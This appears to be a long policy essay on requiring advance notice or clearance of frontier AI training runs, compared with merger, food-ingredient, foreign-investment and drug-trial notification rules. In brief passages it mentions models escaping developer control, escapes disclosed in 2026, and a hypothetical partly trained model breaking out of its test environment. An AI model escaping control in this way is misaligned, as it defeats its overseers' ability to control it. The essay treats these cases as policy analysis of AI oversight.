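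If each of the 100,000 chips in the hypothetical run needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the data centre draws 140 megawatts. An analyst who estimated that power to within 25% would put it between 105 and 175 megawatts, and the number of chips between 75,000 and 125,000. If the analyst assumed that the chips ran at 40% of their peak for 87 days, they would estimate that the run used between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range is slightly narrower than the one the European Commission accepts from the developer itself.

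The 87 days are the difficult part, because the analyst would have to know when training started and stopped, and that the chips did nothing else in between. A developer could also rent half of the chips in one data centre and half in another. Observation is therefore better for finding places where a large run could happen than for identifying a particular run. It would still help an agency with investigative powers, which could look for a new cluster and ask its owner who would use it. Unlike a prospectus or an FTC questionnaire, observation can reveal a developer nobody had thought to ask about.

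### Liability alongside new rules

Amodei wants Congress to add safety rules without weakening liability. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he argues that companies should pay for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying a new AI law shouldn't excuse them. He also disagrees that "liability is enough alone to ensure safety". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's essay, likewise describes the proposed rules as a supplement to tort law. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks the incentives "do not line up", as the $500 million precaution also illustrates.

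Sacks replies that such rules would burden small developers most. He calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition, and objects that it "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a serious objection to frequent audits or embedded evaluators, whose costs don't shrink much with the size of the company. It is much weaker against a notice for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, because the computing for such a run costs about $125 million and the businesses Sacks has in mind would almost never have to file one. A threshold that high would still miss the smaller but dangerous models that Newsom worried about.

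Liability can burden small developers too. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, warned in 2025 that differing state liability rules could put them at a disadvantage, as Weil reports in his reply for LawAI. A large company can hire lawyers in every state and survive a bad verdict, while a startup might go bankrupt.

The prospect of bankruptcy also limits liability's influence on startups. Suppose a startup spends most of its money on a run just above 10²⁶ FLOP and has $100 million left. If the run carries the same 1% chance of $100 billion in harm, the startup can expect to pay only $1 million, so it has almost no financial reason to buy the $500 million precaution, even if it could borrow the money. Exempting small developers from notice and relying on lawsuits instead would leave the government uninformed about the companies that liability restrains least.

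## Proposals to require clearance before training

No American or European rule described so far makes a developer wait for the government's permission before training, but some researchers, legislators and developers want governments to move toward requiring it. Their proposals usually add assessments, tests or a power to stop the run to some form of notice.

### From registration to approval

Registering training runs had support among specialists before any government required it. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, and 51 replied. The list included registering large training runs with the state in advance, and most respondents supported nearly everything on it. This is weak evidence for a law, since agreeing that companies should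 register runs is much easier than agreeing on the consequences for those that don't.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) goes much further and would require developers of the largest models to get approval twice, first to train a model and then to deploy it. When a developer applied to train, the regulator would have a plan, a description of the security and some forecasts based on smaller models. It could judge whether the company could protect the weights and had promised to stop if tests went badly. It could not test the model, so clearance before training is mostly approval of a company and its plans.

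Delay would be the main drawback. The 100,000 chips in the hypothetical run cost about $4.3 million a day, so a 30-day review that left them idle would cost about $130 million, a third of the run's computing cost. But a developer that applied in March, when it settled on the size of the run, could have its answer long before September and avoid that expense.

The 2025 paper "Four institutions" proposes introducing requirements in stages, starting with notice, followed by risk assessments and, possibly, a final stage of approval. An agency that had received notices for a year or two would know how many runs to expect and how well developers' forecasts matched their results. It would be better prepared to approve runs than an agency that had to do so from its first day.

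### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law for frontier companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the outline as more detailed than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The table, which draws on Diario TI and on Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, applies the outline's five principles to the hypothetical run.

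| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on the hypothetical run |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | One assessment around September 1 and another when internal use begins |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed organisations, with a government power to block training, internal use or release | Officials could stop the run, but testers would need at least a partly trained model |
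| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders who check safety practices | Evaluators would probably hear of the run during planning |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve future ones | If the wait began when pre-training ended on November 26, it would last until some time between January 25 and February 24 |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without matching safeguards | To act before September 1, the agency would need a forecast of the model's abilities |

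None of these principles strictly requires clearance, because training can go ahead unless officials step in, but the fifth comes closest. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece with a detailed summary of the essay, the agency could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and suggests CAISSI as the agency, but he doesn't propose specific thresholds. The agency could rely on forecasts, which would often have to come from the developer, or wait for test results, which might mean stopping a run after the developer had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

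The principles don't clearly guarantee notice to the government either. Under the passage Stanton quotes, key sensitive information from the risk assessments should go to "independent evaluators and/or regulators". A company might satisfy a law with that wording by telling only its evaluators, so officials might not learn when training was to begin. Congress could fix this by requiring the company to send the assessment to an agency before the run.

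Embedded evaluators could also notify governments about training runs if the law let them. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls embedding them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They would check that a company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

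The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement by giving researchers time to study a new model before it helps make the next one. According to Diario TI, METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, mainly because the company used its own AI, though Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

Any such law would need careful definitions. If reinforcement learning follows pre-training, the developer and the regulator may disagree about when training has ended and the wait begins. Engineers might also use a partly trained version for research during the run. And a company could release a series of slightly improved models, none "significantly" more capable than the last, and never have to wait.

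### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic has already tried some of these measures. It moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Small-scale internal development continued, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News.

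After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models, although safety and security work can go ahead. In the hypothetical case, the wait would end on December 10. Amodei admits that this is far shorter than the periods he wants in law, the shortest of which is more than four times as long. Diario TI notes that he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

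Anthropic has a kind of internal clearance. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), another critical piece, reports that the company's Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on risk assessments before more powerful training runs. The delay shows that a leading developer can postpone a run without an obvious commercial disaster. It is much weaker evidence about government clearance, because Anthropic chose the standard and will decide for itself in January whether it has met that standard.

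### Other proposals from companies and Congress

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe) before frontier training continues. In a memo on November 30, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI's intelligence could exceed that of humans. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the proposal as requiring developers to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. This resembles clearance, but the memo relies on standards agreed between companies, and Diario TI found no specific role for the government in it. A developer with a weak safety case would then answer to its competitors, who might want to stop it for other reasons or might avoid setting a strict precedent for themselves. Amodei had warned in September that some useful forms of coordination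 between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

Anthropic's draft bill would give the government much less power than Amodei's essay proposed. According to CNA, Politico reported on October 16 that officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model under the bill only when they could show a foreseeable and imminent risk. That risk would have to involve killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

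A run that hasn't started could hardly meet that test. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that even the escapes and break-ins disclosed in 2026 caused no widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. A court could still have found that one of them posed an imminent risk of something worse. Neither Baker Botts' summary nor Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) mentions a duty to give notice before training. The draft would, however, require developers to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

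Critics thought the draft was weaker than Anthropic's earlier position. In June the company had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer sufficient, and that Congress shouldn't override state laws without a federal law at least as strong as the company's proposed framework. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes several people who had read the draft. One of them, Nathan Calvin, objected that it would direct judges to weigh the harm to the developer from restricting a model, but not the harm from leaving it unrestricted. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns.

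The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had circulated a 269-page discussion draft of a broader bill in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have licensed auditors check large developers every six months and would set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer would publish its risk assessment before releasing a model. For the hypothetical run, that could be five months after training began. An auditor might find the run earlier, but 87 days is less than half the time between audits. According to Bot Mutiny, the FRONTIER Act itself would let the government stop the deployment of risky models. An agency might also be able to use the Act's rulemaking powers to require notice of training, if they are as strong as Bullock suggests and depending on how Congress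 words them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most restrictive bill in September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means dissolving the company.

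During the pause, the hypothetical run would presumably be illegal, whatever its developer told the government. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It is less clear whether each training run would need approval too. The ban would be difficult to apply before training because it covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a developer can't be sure in advance whether a model will do that. On a broad reading, the ban might even cover some existing models.

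These proposals are unlikely to become law quickly. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass and that Congress would struggle to override a veto.

### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture concerns the rules' cost to smaller competitors. Hot Air adds that many outside evaluators come from the same AI safety movement as Anthropic, and that Anthropic's associates would be auditing its rivals. It also quotes a sceptic who thinks Anthropic missed its own schedule and now wants the law to make everyone else wait for it to catch up.

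The speed limit would also bind Anthropic, and would slow it most if it were ahead. A company with the most capable model would have to keep that model out of research for two or three months while its rivals caught up. Anthropic's motives may be mixed, but whether the rule would make AI safer doesn't depend on them.

According to a passage reproduced by Hot Air, sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1% of the 10²⁷ FLOP that current frontier models use. That threshold could cover a company that had spent only about $12.5 million on computing. If that description is accurate, the draft is inconsistent with Amodei's written statement that the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies.

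But the June framework on which the draft is based also has a financial test. According to Baker Botts, it covers a developer of very large models only if the developer's yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. If Congress kept that test, most of the small companies that Sacks worries about would not have to file anything.

It would also exempt a startup with little revenue that spent $375 million on the hypothetical run and $400 million on everything else, although the startup's model might be as dangerous as Anthropic's. A simple notice requirement could cover that startup without burdening it much, while the expensive audits could apply only to richer companies.

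Concern about evaluators' independence is reasonable even without Hot Air's suspicions. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Bullock objects that the draft doesn't provide for government licensing of evaluators, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Amodei's later essay allows for evaluators who work for the government or are privately employed with a government licence, which would help with this problem.

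### Assessments that are easy to game

Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that a law could make them honest. He doesn't see how to specify a report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to game if they wanted to. Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy of its own. He proposes independent audits, perhaps by embedded evaluators, but thinks companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

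A clearance rule would give a developer more reason to play down its doubts than a notification rule would, because the developer would lose its run if the assessment looked bad. A notice can also be limited to facts that are relatively easy to check. An official can compare the reported size of a run with the number of chips and how long they ran, but there is no comparable measure of "adequate alignment". However, the facts that are easiest to check are the least useful for judging danger.

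Even a gamed assessment has some value. Mowshowitz has found that companies' voluntary risk reports often reveal embarrassing or alarming things. Officials can also compare a written assessment with later events, and could penalise a developer for giving a false account of its security. They can do this only if the law requires developers to submit the assessment before the run and officials keep it.

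### China

Chinese companies wouldn't have to follow an American clearance rule. Hot Air objects that they release new models almost every month and would never admit Western auditors. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. On this view, the rule would slow the United States down without making it safer.

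Amodei's answer is to slow China through strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on its remote access to data centres, and better protection for model weights and technical secrets. For this purpose, Mowshowitz supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which he lists in connection with the annual defence authorisation act. He also believes the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks.

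The lead is hard to measure. Amodei puts American companies 6 to 12 months ahead at times. The Kimi comparison suggests a smaller gap, but it uses only one index, and OpenAI had a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November. Companies also keep some of their strongest models private, so a ranking of public models may understate their lead.

Suppose every new generation of American models had to wait 90 days and Chinese developers never waited. If American research stopped completely during each wait, two generations would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a one-year lead. The real loss would be smaller, since people and older models could continue working. It would still be serious if the lead is short, and it would grow if an agency extended the wait.

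This objection barely applies to notification. The hypothetical developer could email the government in March and still begin training on September 1, so China would gain no time.

### Officials with the power to say no

A law that lets officials stop dangerous training runs also lets them stop harmless ones. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Amodei does ask for "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but he doesn't specify what a developer could do if officials ignored it.

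Officials made such judgement calls in 2026 without a clearance law. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* describes how the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Neil Chilson, a critic of that decision, argued that informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with good connections. Dean Ball called the June restrictions an informal licensing regime, and wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that even the administration didn't know what a company had to do to get its model approved.

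Ball's account also suggests that a clearance agency needs enough competent staff. He says CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of that period. The administration had hired a new head of the centre with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. Ball expected that officials with no standard to apply would refuse every request. If such an agency had to clear the hypothetical run, the chips might sit idle in September because nobody had read the application. Under a law that required only notice, the run would start on time even if the agency did nothing with the notice.

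Bullock thinks it might make sense to limit emergency powers if one doesn't trust the president to use them responsibly, particularly if the president dislikes a certain AI company. That may explain why Anthropic's draft requires a judge's order. But a court that can act only against an imminent catastrophe gives little protection against a badly planned run. Congress could set a lower standard of proof for a short delay than for a long one. Officials could then get 30 days to examine a worrying plan, but would need much better evidence to stop it indefinitely.

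### From notice to licensing

Some opponents of notification accept that a short notice is harmless but fear what might follow. They expect that an agency receiving training plans will eventually see one that worries it, and that legislators will then ask why it had no power to act and add a waiting period or a licence. This prediction has some basis, since "Four institutions" deliberately proposes much the same sequence. Demands for stronger powers also came early in the short life of the proposed American reporting rule. Before it was finished, critics complained that officials would have no power to stop a run.

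There is only limited evidence for this fear so far. The American survey of 2024 never became a licensing system, and companies that must notify the European Commission still don't need its approval, though neither case covers a long period. What Ball regards as de facto licensing appeared in a country with no duty to notify, after an executive order that explicitly disclaimed licensing. Officials there learned about the models through voluntary contact and used powers written for other purposes, so the lack of a notification law did not protect companies from informal vetoes.

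To make notification less likely to turn into a clearance requirement, a law could state that a developer may start training on its planned date unless Congress passes another law. The law could also expire unless Congress renewed it, as the audit and transparency rules in the House discussion draft would after three years.

Neither clause would remove the risk of informal pressure. An official who hears of the hypothetical run in March can ask the company to change or postpone it before training starts, when it is easiest to agree. A company that depends on government contracts might not feel free to refuse, even if the law allows it to. It therefore matters which agency receives the notices. CAISI belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose export powers the government used against Anthropic in June. If Congress had companies notify CAISI, it could bar staff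 from sharing the notices with the Bureau unless a notice showed a specific threat.

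## What notification has done in other industries

Opponents of AI notices fear that they would lead to licensing, while supporters expect them to make developers more careful. AI itself offers little evidence for either view, because the first formal duty to report training runs dates only from 2024. But American officials have received advance notices from other industries for decades. The best evidence comes from mergers, because an amendment that took effect in 2001 excused many companies from giving notice without changing the law on harmful mergers.

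| | What triggers a notice | Timing | If the company says nothing | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | In 2026, generally a deal above $133.9 million | Before completion, usually with a 30-day wait | Fine of up to $53,088 a day | Investigations of newly exempt deals fell by more than 90% after 2001 |
| Food ingredients | A company's own conclusion that a substance is safe | No deadline, because notice is voluntary | Nothing | Unknown |
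| Foreign investment | A deal that may affect national security; some filings compulsory since the 2018 reform | Usually before completion, with a first review of 30 or 45 days | Officials can review the deal later, and the President can undo it | In 2025, officials looked into 90 unfiled deals and requested nine filings |
| Drug trials | A plan to test an experimental drug on people | 30 days before the trial | The trial is unlawful | Officials stopped about 9% of first applications in the year to September 2013 |

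### Mergers

Congress banned anticompetitive acquisitions in 1914 and closed a large loophole in 1950, but companies still didn't have to tell the government before merging. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) describes how rivals combined quietly, and by the time officials found out, the companies had mixed their assets and were very hard to separate. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) mentions El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's case took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. Senator Philip Hart complained in 1975 that if the *Wall Street Journal* missed a merger, officials might miss it too.

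The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires both companies in a merger or acquisition above a certain size to notify the FTC and the Justice Department. They usually have to wait 30 days before completing the deal. If officials want more information, they can send a "second request", and the companies must wait another 30 days after answering it. After that, the companies can go ahead unless officials take action. *United States 2026 HSR notification thresholds announced* (Baker McKenzie, 2026) gives the current size threshold and the maximum fine for violations.

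The US premerger notification system requires companies to notify the government of a planned merger and then wait before completing it. After 50 years, it hasn't become a licensing system, which is some evidence against the fear that notice requirements inevitably turn into approval requirements. There has been pressure to ask companies for more information, though. The FTC expanded the notification form under President Biden, and a federal court in Texas struck down the change about a year later.

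Officials rarely intervene in the mergers that companies report. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for fiscal 2025 counts 2,006 reported deals, 41 second requests for information and 18 enforcement actions. Only two of those actions involved deals that companies had not reported. This could mean that small, unreported deals are seldom harmful, or that officials seldom find them.

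*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) uses the 2001 change to test which explanation is right. The amendment took effect that February and raised the main threshold from about $15 million to $50 million. The agencies could still challenge a merger of any size, but they were no longer automatically notified of the smaller ones.

The study compares newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies had to report throughout. It also compares mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to harm competition, with other mergers. A recession or a stock-market boom should affect both types of merger. But if the lack of notice emboldened companies to buy their rivals, same-industry mergers should have increased relative to the others, and only among the newly exempt mergers.

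The table shows yearly averages from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018).

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| All notices | 2,972 | 955 |
| Notices of newly exempt mergers | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Investigations of newly exempt mergers | 160 | 12 |
| Mergers that companies still had to report | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations of those mergers | 286 | 250 |
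| Blocked mergers of any size | 13 | 9 |

Before 2001 the agencies investigated about 7.5% of the smaller mergers, and afterwards about 0.75%. The later rate is based on 12 investigations a year, which is partly an estimate. Wollmann had the Justice Department's figure for unreported deals but not the FTC's, and doubled it to cover both. The rate for larger mergers stayed at just under 20%, so officials had not generally lost interest in mergers.

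Wollmann estimates that the change led to about 324 additional mergers a year between companies in the same industry, or 235 to 241 if one leaves out either the very large deals or the software industry. This suggests that the main effect of notice was to discourage companies from attempting some mergers, which the number of blocked deals would not show.

The study is limited as evidence for notice alone, because the newly exempt companies also no longer had to wait 30 days before completing a deal. Some may have bought a rival because they could finish the purchase before anyone objected. But officials could still have investigated afterwards and almost never did, which suggests that the missing information mattered a great deal.

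Stapp accepts that the study shows notification rules affect merger activity but doubts that the additional mergers were harmful. The industry categories are often far broader than the markets companies compete in, so two companies in the same category may not be rivals. Some of the mergers may have benefited customers, and the agencies could spend the time they saved on more important cases. There were also too few blocked mergers, before or after 2001, to measure a change reliably. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, another study of the same reform, links it to a shift towards same-industry deals, but also towards larger ones, and the patterns were very different in manufacturing and services.

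Wollmann's later study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, addresses some of Stapp's doubts for one industry. It examines about 4,000 changes in the ownership of American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, about half of which companies had to report. When a reported purchase would have greatly reduced local competition, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in almost 90% of cases. It almost never did so for similar purchases that were exempt from reporting. After these exempt purchases, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and more of them went to hospital.

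Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis clinic purchase would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. The estimate comes from a model and excludes the companies' own costs, but those would have to be more than $2 billion to reverse the result. Dialysis is an unusually favourable case for notification, because patients need a clinic nearby and even a small purchase can leave them with no alternative.

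Companies may also tell the public less when officials rely on public information. Barrios and Wollmann studied a rule that requires listed companies to promptly announce any purchase worth at least 10% of their assets. Among deals exempt from merger notification, announcements rose by 34% at that threshold, while the share of mergers within the same industry fell by 11%. They found no such fall among deals that the antitrust agencies already knew about. Managers apparently avoided buying rivals when they would have had to announce the purchase. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann also found that mergers with undisclosed prices increased by nearly 50% after 2001, relative to mergers with published prices.

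Officials may not be able to rely on prospectuses and press releases to learn about training runs, because a developer that expects officials to act on what it publishes has a reason to publish less. A developer that has already filed a confidential notice has less to gain by withholding information from the public.

However, merger notices discourage companies because they expose a deal to a law that can stop it. No American law prohibits a training run on the grounds that the resulting model may be dangerous. The hypothetical developer could report its run in full and have little to fear, so a notice would probably change its behaviour much less than a merger notice changes a company's. The comparison works better in Europe, where developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risk whether or not they notify.

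Merger officials can also learn a lot from a form. They often start with a measure of market concentration, which a merger raises by twice the product of the two companies' market shares in percent. If two of ten equal companies merge, it rises by 2 × 10 × 10, or 200 points. If two of three equal companies merge, it rises by about 2,200. The number measures something close to the harm the law is meant to prevent, although economists argue about where a market begins and ends. No comparable calculation turns 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP into a probability of a cyberattack.

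Merger notification also covers far more companies than AI notification would. Merger officials need notices to find a few dozen worrying deals among about 2,000 a year, whereas the Commerce Department expected its AI rule to cover 15 companies at most. An AI agency could telephone the developers it knew about. A formal rule would mainly help it find developers it didn't know about, get information from those that wouldn't answer, and keep accurate records. The agency would also need technical staff, while the merger agencies already have experienced lawyers and economists.

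### Food ingredients

American food companies can add a substance to food without Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval if experts generally recognise it as safe for that use. The company decides for itself whether a substance qualifies. It can then send the FDA a notice explaining its reasoning, and the agency replies with a "no questions" letter if it finds nothing to object to. The company can also start selling without sending a notice.

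This resembles informal sharing by AI developers and has the same limitation. The FDA knows how many notices it has received but can't count the substances that companies never mentioned. Any estimate has to rely on other evidence, such as product labels and trade publications, and will miss ingredients that don't appear there. Companies could therefore be leaving out many substances even if the FDA receives many voluntary notices. Similarly, it's impossible to tell from CAISI's 40 evaluations how many models it never saw.

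Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA in March 2025 to explore ending this practice, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). (GRAS stands for "generally recognized as safe".) On August 11, 2026, the FDA proposed requiring notice. Comments are due by December 9, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026). The rule would cover human food, animal food and materials that touch food, with seven exceptions. One is for uses that have already received a "no questions" letter from the FDA.

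The proposal does not require approval. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More* (2026) explains that companies could sell a substance before submitting the notice and during the FDA's review. The European rule on AI models is similar in that a developer may already be training when its notice arrives.

For substances already on the market, companies could at first send a shorter notice without safety data (Beveridge & Diamond, *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations*, 2026). The FDA would then have a much better list of what Americans eat, even before it judged whether any of the substances were dangerous. But compiling the list would take a long time. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole* (2026), the rule would take effect 60 days after the FDA finalized it, and companies would have another 18 months to comply. If the FDA published a final rule on July 1, 2027, compliance would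 not be due until about the end of February 2029. If an AI rule followed the same schedule, several generations of models could appear before developers had to comply.

Much of the opposition to the FDA's proposed notification rule for food substances repeats the arguments against Biden's AI reporting rule. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) notes doubts about the FDA's legal authority to require notices, and Arnall Golden Gregory expects a serious court challenge. For years the FDA maintained that compulsory notices would take too many resources, and Kelley Drye's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) asks whether the agency could run the programme now.

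The FDA's change of mind is only weak evidence that voluntary notice failed. It came after a political campaign against food additives, and there are no results yet from a compulsory system. The case does show that a government can rely on voluntary notices for years and still lack a basic inventory.

Resources would be a smaller problem for an AI agency, which would receive a handful of notices a year, but the notices would be harder to interpret. A food ingredient exists before its maker sends the notice, so laboratories can test it using established toxicological methods, and the maker can include the results. A developer planning a training run does not yet have the model to test, and researchers are still working out how to test finished models.

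### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign deals for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs the committee, which is made up of seven government departments and two White House offices. Its authority comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote specifically for foreign investment. Biden used the same Act to require the AI reports, but he had to rely on its general power to collect information.

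For most of the history of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), companies filed only if they chose to. Many did so because the government normally cannot reopen a deal once CFIUS has finished reviewing it, unless a company has misled officials or broken its commitments. If nobody files, the committee can review the deal even after it is completed, and the President can order the buyer to sell.

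No AI developer has been offered such protection. Anthropic showed its models to officials before release in 2026, and the Commerce Department restricted the models three days after the launch. An AI law could protect developers that give full and accurate notice from later orders based on the same facts. But that protection is harder to promise for a model than for a purchase, because users may discover abilities in the model that nobody had noticed.

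In 2018, Congress required filings for certain sensitive deals but kept them voluntary for most deals. It was mainly concerned that Chinese investors were acquiring sensitive American technology through deals that the committee never saw or had no power to review. Voluntary filing works poorly for such deals. A buyer that expects approval has reason to file for the legal protection, but one that expects a refusal may prefer to complete the deal quietly.

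Officials still have to search for unfiled deals. A&O Shearman reports that in 2025 the committee dealt with 347 filed deals and investigated another 90 that companies hadn't filed. It opened formal inquiries into 62 of those 90 and requested filings for nine. Many of the 90 may not have required a filing, so the figure isn't a count of violations, and it leaves out any deals the committee missed. Still, the figures suggest that a notification rule works better if somebody has the job of looking for missing notices.

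The government shutdown in late 2025 disrupted CFIUS operations for about a month and a half, according to Clifford Chance (2026), and was probably one reason the committee made fewer inquiries into unfiled deals. By law, the committee's review deadlines also pause when its funding lapses. If an AI law had a waiting period with the same rule, and a 45-day shutdown left the 100,000 chips in the hypothetical run idle, the delay would cost about $194 million. A notice requirement with no waiting period would avoid that cost.

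Foreign investment review deals with fewer cases than merger control and relies less on settled science. It shows that officials can make national security decisions without an agreed formula. But they usually know who the buyer is, what it wants to buy and which technology is involved, and intelligence agencies can investigate the buyer. With AI, the government may know the company very well and still have little idea what its next model will be able to do. CFIUS also has a much larger pool of experts. Its member departments have their own specialists, and in 2025 it added a research office of scientists and engineers.

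### Drug trials

A drug company that wants to test a new medicine on people must first submit an application to the FDA. Under the FDA's *SOPP 8201*, a procedure for its staff, the application takes effect after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The company doesn't need a letter of approval. The FDA can also use a hold to suspend a trial that has already started, as the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* explains.

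For a run starting on September 1, the same rule would require the developer to file by August 2. Officials could stop the run before it began if they found the security plan inadequate. If they did nothing, training would start on schedule. If the partly trained model tried to break out of its test environment in October, officials could suspend training until the developer fixed the problem.

The FDA rarely uses its power to stop a trial from starting. FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* reports that between October 2012 and September 2013 the agency received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, about 9%, on hold within 30 days. The reasons included problems with manufacturing, animal test results and trial design. The other applicants could start on time, so a regulator can have the power to stop an activity without delaying most of it. The figure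 doesn't show how many of the 125 trials would have hurt anyone, or how many companies improved their plans beforehand because they knew the FDA would read them.

It may also understate the burden. In Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*, the lawyer and former FDA official Marc Scheineson says the agency may start asking questions on day 29 and continue until the company has supplied something like a small application for full approval. An AI company in that position might agree to almost anything to avoid leaving its chips idle. Most of the AI waiting periods proposed in 2026 come after training, when a delay affects the use of a model rather than the training run.

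The FDA receives about 1,500 initial applications a year, so its reviewers have many earlier cases to compare with a new one. If an AI agency received 15 notices a year and stopped 9% of the training runs, it would stop one or two a year. After five years, it would have fewer than ten stopped runs from which to learn whether it was being too strict or too lenient.

Drug reviewers also start with better evidence. By the time a company applies, it has made the drug and tested it on animals. An AI developer's closest equivalent is a set of results from smaller models, which may be a poor guide to a larger one, as GPT-3 showed.

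The timing of the danger also differs. The first volunteer in a drug trial may be at risk from the first dose, so it makes sense for the FDA to concentrate on the 30 days before the trial starts. A model can do almost nothing on its first day of training and becomes more capable over the following weeks. An AI agency would probably find the power to suspend a run partway through more useful than the chance to object before it starts, provided the developer had to report what it observed during training.

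## How the cases compare

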